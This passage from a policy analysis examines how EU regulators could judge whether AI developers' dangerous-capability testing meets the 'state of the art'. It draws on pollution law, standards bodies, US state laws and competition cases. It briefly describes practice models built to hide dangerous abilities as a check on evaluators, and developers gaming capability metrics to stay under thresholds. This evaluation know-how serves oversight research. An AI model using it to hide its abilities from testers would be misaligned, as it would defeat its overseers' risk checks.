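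The AI Office could reduce this uncertainty by warning a provider first. Suppose in January it asks the low spender why it allowed only ten attempts. In February it explains in a structured dialogue that independent groups have found far more dangerous abilities with 100 attempts, and that it expects at least that many from now on. If the provider releases its next model in June after again allowing only ten, it can hardly claim to be surprised by a fine. Developers release new models so often that a warning about one could affect the testing of the next within months.

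A bare request for information would be a weaker warning, because asking about ten attempts does not establish that ten are too few. A formal order would be clearer, but Article 93 doesn't expressly let the Commission order compliance with Article 55. If the Commission's own evaluation of a model raised serious concern, it could require the provider to reduce the risk and might include further testing among the measures. The provider could object that testing measures a risk without reducing it. A binding commitment would avoid much of this dispute, but the provider would have to choose to offer one.

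The Commission could also set a very small fine in its first case. In 2003, when it first penalised AC-Treuhand for helping a different cartel, it fined the company only €1,000 because the approach was new. A similar decision against an AI developer would show others what the Commission considered inadequate, and the developer could challenge it in court without risking hundreds of millions of euros.

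A warning makes a fine foreseeable, but it can't change what Article 55 requires. The low-spending developer could disagree with the AI Office's letter and ask the Court of Justice to decide whether ten attempts reflected the state of the art. The letter would be evidence only of the AI Office's opinion.

### How the low spender's case might end

The Commission's best argument against the low-spending developer is probably that it made too few attempts at each task. Suppose the developer's model can solve some difficult tasks about once in 100 attempts. With ten attempts at such a task, the developer would have only about a 10% chance of seeing the model succeed, compared with about 63% for 100 attempts. A misuser could make 100 attempts in an afternoon for little money. Because the Code ties elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers, the Commission could argue that ten attempts are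 too few, regardless of how many other developers make.

The low-spending provider might answer that its monitoring would block a suspicious account long before the hundredth attempt. Officials could check this by trying to make 100 attempts themselves. If they succeeded, the provider would lose its best explanation for stopping at ten.

The Commission would have more trouble proving that the red-teaming was too short. The low spender tested for one week and its rival for six, but nobody can calculate what five more weeks would have found in the low spender's model. Officials could continue the testing themselves under Article 92, and if they found a serious weakness, they could require the company to fix it. They would still have to prove that a competent tester would have continued after the first week, and on the evidence available in 2026 the low spender would probably win that part of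 the case.

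## Ways to supply a shared measure

The Commission would struggle to prove that the low spender's week of red-teaming was too short, because no agreed document sets out how long is enough. A regulator, a standards body or the developers could write one. Other industries have tried several approaches.

| Basis of the measure | Who decides | How long it takes | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert assessment | A regulator, with scientific advice | Perhaps months for each update | Proposed EU register of state-of-the-art measures |
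| Data from working plants | Experts from governments, industry and environmental groups, then a vote by governments | Usually four to five years | EU documents on best available techniques |
| Average of the best performers | Legislators choose the formula and a regulator applies it | Little time once comparable data exist | US Clean Air Act |
| Technical standards | Committees of standards bodies | Usually several years | Harmonised standards under the AI Act |
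| Each company's own framework | The developer | As long as the developer takes to write it | California's SB 53 |

### An expert process run by the AI Office

In April 2026, Eder, Oueslati and 15 colleagues proposed a process designed for the Code in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. They start from the Code's definition of the state of the art as a forefront beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever providers accept, so they argue that scholars, civil society and independent experts must also judge methods to go beyond it. Anyone, including a provider, could advance the state of the art, as long as others could check the claim through peer review, independent reproduction or structured questioning of experts.

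Eder and colleagues distinguish best practice from the higher standard by who has validated the method. A provider can therefore meet the higher standard even when every provider already uses the best known method.

They propose three criteria for whether a measure qualifies. The earlier example, in which an elicitation technique raised a hacking score from 15% to 55%, shows how each would work.

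- **Availability** means that providers could feasibly adopt the measure. The technique would pass, since university groups had already used it. According to The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026), the inventor might have to disclose only part of a method if full publication would create a security risk.
- **Proportionality** means that the measure offers the best available trade-off between effectiveness and burden. If the risk is high or uncertain, the precautionary principle can justify a more demanding measure at greater cost.
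- **Verifiability** means that people other than the provider can examine the evidence. Two independent reproductions would be good evidence here.

The process has three steps. First, monitoring identifies gaps in current practice, such as a new risk that nobody tests for well. Companies, academics and others then develop measures to fill the gaps and send their evidence to the AI Office. Finally, the Office decides whether each measure meets the criteria, with help from the Scientific Panel if necessary, and announces the result. Eder and colleagues also want secure channels for submitting evidence and a public register of current measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

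A register like this would let a laboratory show a secret technique to the AI Office in confidence. Officials could then tell other developers what level of elicitation to reach without teaching the public how to bring out a dangerous ability. But the laboratory would still have little commercial reason to share the technique.

Proportionality is the hardest criterion to apply. A test lies on the "optimal frontier" of effectiveness and burden if no other test gives as much information with less burden. Many tests can meet that condition at once, as Mougan and colleagues found with their three hacking tests, so the register could list all three without helping a provider choose between them.

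The AI Office would have to add amounts to its entries to settle the low spender's case. It might write that a provider should allow at least 100 attempts at each hacking task if someone misusing the model could make that many. Stating an amount would give providers fair warning. A provider could still challenge the amount, but a court would probably give it more weight than a letter from an official, because independent scientists would have examined the evidence.

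The register would also depend on the quality of the research behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that evidence on how well risk-management practices work in the real world remains limited. Officials could record with some confidence that models score higher on hacking tests when given tools, but they would have much less evidence on how long a red-teaming exercise should last.

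### Best available techniques in pollution law

European pollution law also requires companies to keep up with technical progress while taking account of cost, and officials have spent decades turning that duty into numbers. Under the European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2024), large industrial installations need permits, and authorities base the permit conditions on "best available techniques". Techniques are "best" if they are the most effective at protecting the environment as a whole, and "available" if the sector can use them under economically and technically viable conditions, considering "the costs and advantages". A technique can qualify even if nobody in the EU uses it yet, as long as operators have reasonable access to it. The directive has a separate category, "emerging techniques", for promising methods that still need commercial development.

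EU-BRITE, a European Commission bureau in Seville, organises the work. For each sector, a group of more than 100 experts from governments, industry and environmental organisations collects data from plants and writes a reference document. Representatives of the member states vote on the document's conclusions, which permitting authorities use to set limits. By June 2024 the bureau had issued 34 of these documents.

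The conclusions give the range of emissions that plants achieve in normal operation with the best available techniques. Each range is an average over a stated period under specified reference conditions, so officials in Poland and Portugal can compare their plants. AI testing has no comparable document. One would have to state the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and the elicitation behind every score. Developers would benefit from agreeing on that format even if they never agreed on a limit, because a regulator could then see how their testing differed.

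The process is slow. *Seville Process*, an article from the Federation of German Industries (BDI), puts the typical time from start of work to adoption at five years. The Czech Ministry of the Environment (2024) says that a review takes four to five years and that one took nine, although the timetable allowed two. New rules should shorten the process. According to Europalov's *Industriutslippsdirektivet (IED)* (2026), a Norwegian guide to the changes, the member states backed draft rules in July 2026 that limit the writing of each document to four years and require an update within eight.

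Even four years would be too long for AI. A working group that began in summer 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have finished in summer 2026 with data mostly from models that by then nobody considered dangerous.

Pollution law's treatment of cost would be easier to copy. Authorities normally have to keep emissions within the agreed range, but *Provisions for activities listed in Annex I*, the British copy of the relevant chapter, allows less strict limits "in specific cases". The operator's costs must be disproportionately high compared with the environmental benefit because of the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics. A company's weak finances are not among the listed reasons. The authority must record why it granted the exception.

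An equivalent rule for AI might excuse a provider from a test if its model's unusual design made the test exceptionally expensive, but not if the provider had run short of money or chosen an early launch date. This handles cost more clearly than an open-ended weighing of costs and benefits, because the provider starts with a definite requirement and has to justify departing from it.

### The average of the best performers

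The United States has used a simpler method for hazardous air pollutants such as mercury. Before 1990, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide how much risk from each pollutant was acceptable, and it set standards for only seven in two decades. Congress then changed the Clean Air Act so that the agency could start from the emission levels that the cleanest plants already achieved.

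Under section 112(d) of the Act, existing plants must at least match the average performance of the best 12% in their category for which the EPA has data. In a category with fewer than 30 plants, the average comes from the best five. Lawyers call this minimum the "floor". The EPA ignores cost when it calculates the floor but considers it when deciding whether to require more. New plants face a stricter floor, the level that the best-controlled similar plant achieves in practice.

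Suppose the AI Office applied the rule to eight developers. The figures in this example are invented and include the number of attempts at each hacking task and the working days spent on red-teaming. For the last column, an outside institute trained a practice model to hide 20 dangerous abilities, and each developer tested it with its usual methods.

| Developer | Attempts at each task | Days of red-teaming | Hidden abilities found, out of 20 |
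|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 12 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 16 |
| D | 20 | 40 | 11 |
| E | 10 | 15 | 14 |
| F | 10 | 25 | 9 |
| G | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| H | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| **Average of the best five** | **42** | **26** | **12.4** |

With only eight developers, the rule uses the best five in each column. For attempts, the calculation is

(100 + 50 + 30 + 20 + 10) ÷ 5 = 42

The AI Office would get a definite number without deciding how much testing was ideal or putting a value on a catastrophe. The low spender's ten attempts would fall well short of that number, and it could not defend them by pointing to the cost. Developers G and H, whose testing is poor in every column, would have to improve a great deal.

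But the number of attempts measures effort, whereas a plant's emissions are the pollution the law is trying to reduce. Developer A makes the most attempts and finds only 8 hidden abilities. Developer E finds 14 with 10 attempts and 15 days, perhaps because it has better testers, yet it would break both effort floors. A floor based on abilities found would be much fairer to E, but it would need an independent body to build new practice models regularly, because developers could prepare for ones they had seen. And a developer that found every planted ability might still miss a real one of a different kind.

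No developer in the table meets all three floors. When the EPA calculated a separate floor for each pollutant, American manufacturers made a similar complaint, calling the result a "Franken-plant" assembled from the best parts of several real ones. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the EPA's approach in *U.S. Sugar Corp. v. EPA* (2016). Combining floors may be reasonable for AI testing too, since a developer that makes many attempts can usually hire more red-teamers. It would be less reasonable if all the tests had to share the same few days before release.

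A single company can also shift the average substantially. If A made 1,000 attempts instead of 100, the floor would rise from 42 to 222 and all seven of its competitors would fail, even though nobody had shown that the extra attempts revealed anything. The median of the best five would stay at 30. In a category with 200 plants, the best 12% would be 24 plants, so one outlier would affect the average less. Among eight developers, the best five are most of the industry, so the average includes a company that makes only ten attempts.

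Regular updates would create a different problem, because each one could raise the floor. Suppose every developer below 42 raised its attempts to 42 and the AI Office repeated the calculation a year later. The new floor would be about 55, the next would be about 64, and later ones would keep approaching A's 100. Every developer would eventually have to match the one that made the most attempts, whether or not that was a good use of time. The EPA has avoided this. It reviews its standards at least every eight years, but the appeals court in Washington held in 2013 that it need not recalculate the floor each time.

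The rule also requires nothing where the whole industry omits a precaution. If none of the eight developers runs biology trials with people, the average is zero, and so is the floor. This is the tugboat problem again, and it makes the rule unsuitable as the only measure. It would work better as a minimum for tests that several companies already run and report in the same way.

### Harmonised and international standards

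Article 55 already allows for a shared measure, because it presumes that a provider following a harmonised standard complies. However, the European Commission's first request for standards under the Act covers high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, the Commission may request standards for other parts of the Act later.

The work on high-risk systems shows that standards may not be ready when the rules are due to start. In October 2025, ten months before the rules for those systems were then due to apply, a business association complained that most of the technical standards were still drafts (MLex, *AI Act's enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says*, 2025). The European Commission proposed starting the rules only once it had confirmed that enough standards and other support were available, but the legislators chose fixed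 later dates.

A standard for general-purpose models might also be less demanding than the Code. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the definition of "state of the art" in the Commission's request to the standards bodies. The definition largely repeats Guide 2, adds that the technique must be "accepted as good practice", and does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. This is closer to what the Code calls best practice. If the Commission used the same definition for general-purpose models, a provider could use methods that would not satisfy the Code and still gain a presumption of compliance.

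*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) calls the definition vague "to the point of being circular", because it is unclear whether standards must follow the state of the art or determine it. In AI testing, a handful of companies could establish a practice, send their staff to the committee that writes it into a standard, and then cite that standard as proof that the practice is adequate. Breaking this circle would require outside evidence, such as a university's finding that the standard test misses half of a model's abilities.

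Standards bodies have mostly worked on how to test AI systems and have left others to decide how much testing is enough. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI, in 2023, and have been preparing a separate series on testing. A certificate under the management standard can show that a company plans and reviews its work in an orderly way, but not that ten attempts at a hacking task are enough.

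Standards could still resolve some problems that limit the other methods. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for statistical certification, argues that no major regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or explained how to verify it. A standard could set the confidence level required for a claim about a failure rate, which would determine the minimum number of test requests. It could also require developers to report their attempts, tools and computing budgets.

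Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications" if it has requested a standard and finds that the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or produced something inadequate. These specifications also give a presumption of compliance and can cover general-purpose models. They would be the nearest thing in EU law to a government minimum for testing, but the Commission would need the same technical evidence as the standards committees to write them.

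### Measures that developers set for themselves

California holds each developer to its own measure, so the state does not have to write one. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and attaches its duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and how it takes account of recognised standards and industry best practice. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

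New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

These laws let a regulator build a case by comparing a company's conduct with its own promises, an approach that succeeded against British Airways. They also give a cautious company a reason to promise less, although customers, researchers and the press can criticize vague promises once the company publishes them.

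Each such framework binds only the company that wrote it, so the frameworks do not yet provide a shared measure. If the laws required every framework to report attempts, tools and testing time in the same format, a regulator could use the reports to compare companies and calculate a floor like the one in the example.

The AI Office is unlikely to find a ready-made measure in other countries. Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading developer. None of the 19 imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings.

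The White House has obtained promises from the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor should assess them, and an independent board committee should oversee the other three layers.

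In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These standards are internal to the companies, and the government has not prescribed a level of testing. The six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) could therefore adopt six different minimums.

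The pledges are also voluntary, though Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

An outside auditor could still catch a company that ignored its own rules. But if those rules allowed one attempt at each hacking task, the auditor could confirm only that the company had made one. The companies' agreement to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices may be the more promising commitment. If they published those standards and practices with supporting evidence, the AI Office could cite them against a signatory in Europe.

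### Why perplexity does not measure testing

In a separate proposal on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards required at each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

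Language models predict text in small pieces called tokens. If a model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. A better predictor gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that limits based on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

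Both companies were discussing a model's ability, not the quality of its testing. If two developers train identical models, the models have the same perplexity even if one developer tests for a weekend and the other for six weeks. A better measure of capability would not reveal the difference in testing either, since the models are equally capable.

A capability measure could help decide which models need the most testing, much as the AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify models with systemic risk. Kaplan's objections would matter for this use, because a developer might game the score to stay below the threshold. Once a model crossed the threshold, the AI Office would still have to decide what testing the developer had to do.

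### Capture, outdated measures and collusion

Any process that needs experienced testers will depend heavily on the companies that employ them. These companies might push for a low standard to save time and money, or for a high one because having to run a €2 million trial on every model would burden a start-up more than Google. Similarly, BDI says pollution rules are especially costly for small and medium-sized firms.

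Including other people in the process reduces the danger. Environmental groups take part in the Seville working groups, and governments vote on the results. Eder and colleagues would let academics and civil society submit evidence directly to the AI Office. But participation is of limited use to people who have never had deep access to a leading model, so independent testers would also need access and money. The AI Office could also accept cheaper methods that work equally well, which would make it harder for large companies to use an expensive test as a barrier.

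A shared measure can also become outdated. According to a status list from EU-BRITE, the reference documents on polymers and speciality inorganic chemicals date from August 2007, and the one on the surface treatment of metals and plastics dates from August 2006. EU-BRITE scheduled the final meeting of that last document's review for the autumn of 2026. If a testing standard for AI were updated as rarely, developers could spend years citing tests that their models had already mastered.

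The simplest reply is to give each part of the measure a different lifespan. Rules on reporting and statistical confidence could last for years, while a list of approved hacking tests might expire after six months. Regulators could also treat the measure as a minimum, so that a provider that knew of a better test could not rely on an old one. That would protect safety but reduce legal certainty, because a provider that followed every listed step could still be in breach. A reasonable compromise would spare such a provider fines unless it knew, or clearly should have known, that the listed test no longer worked.

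Collusion is harder to detect, and it has happened with a different technology. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for restricting competition in diesel exhaust cleaning. Between 2009 and 2014 they held regular technical meetings with Daimler about systems that inject a urea solution, known as AdBlue, to remove nitrogen oxides. The companies agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far cars should travel between refills, and shared estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. In the Commission's view, they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and avoided competing to do so. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development.

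A similar agreement between AI developers could lower what the state of the art requires. If, in the invented example, A and B agreed to make only 20 attempts at each task, the average of the best five would fall from 42 to 20, even though the other six companies had changed nothing. Developers could get a similar result without an agreement if each watched the others and cut its testing in response. Competition law would be much harder to apply to that conduct, because it generally allows companies to adapt independently to what their rivals do.

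Developers need not avoid meeting to discuss tests. In the car case, the Commission told the manufacturers that some cooperation, such as standardising the AdBlue filler neck and discussing AdBlue's quality, raised no competition concerns. By analogy, AI developers could probably agree on a common format for reporting attempts, or on a minimum that each remained free to exceed. They would take a serious risk if they agreed not to exceed that minimum, or secretly exchanged plans for how little testing their next models would receive.

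A regulator can make collusion less rewarding by including results from universities and government institutes in the measure, since A and B could not remove those results by testing less. Competition law also gives cartel members a reason to report the cartel. Daimler revealed the arrangement to the Commission and avoided a fine of about €727 million.
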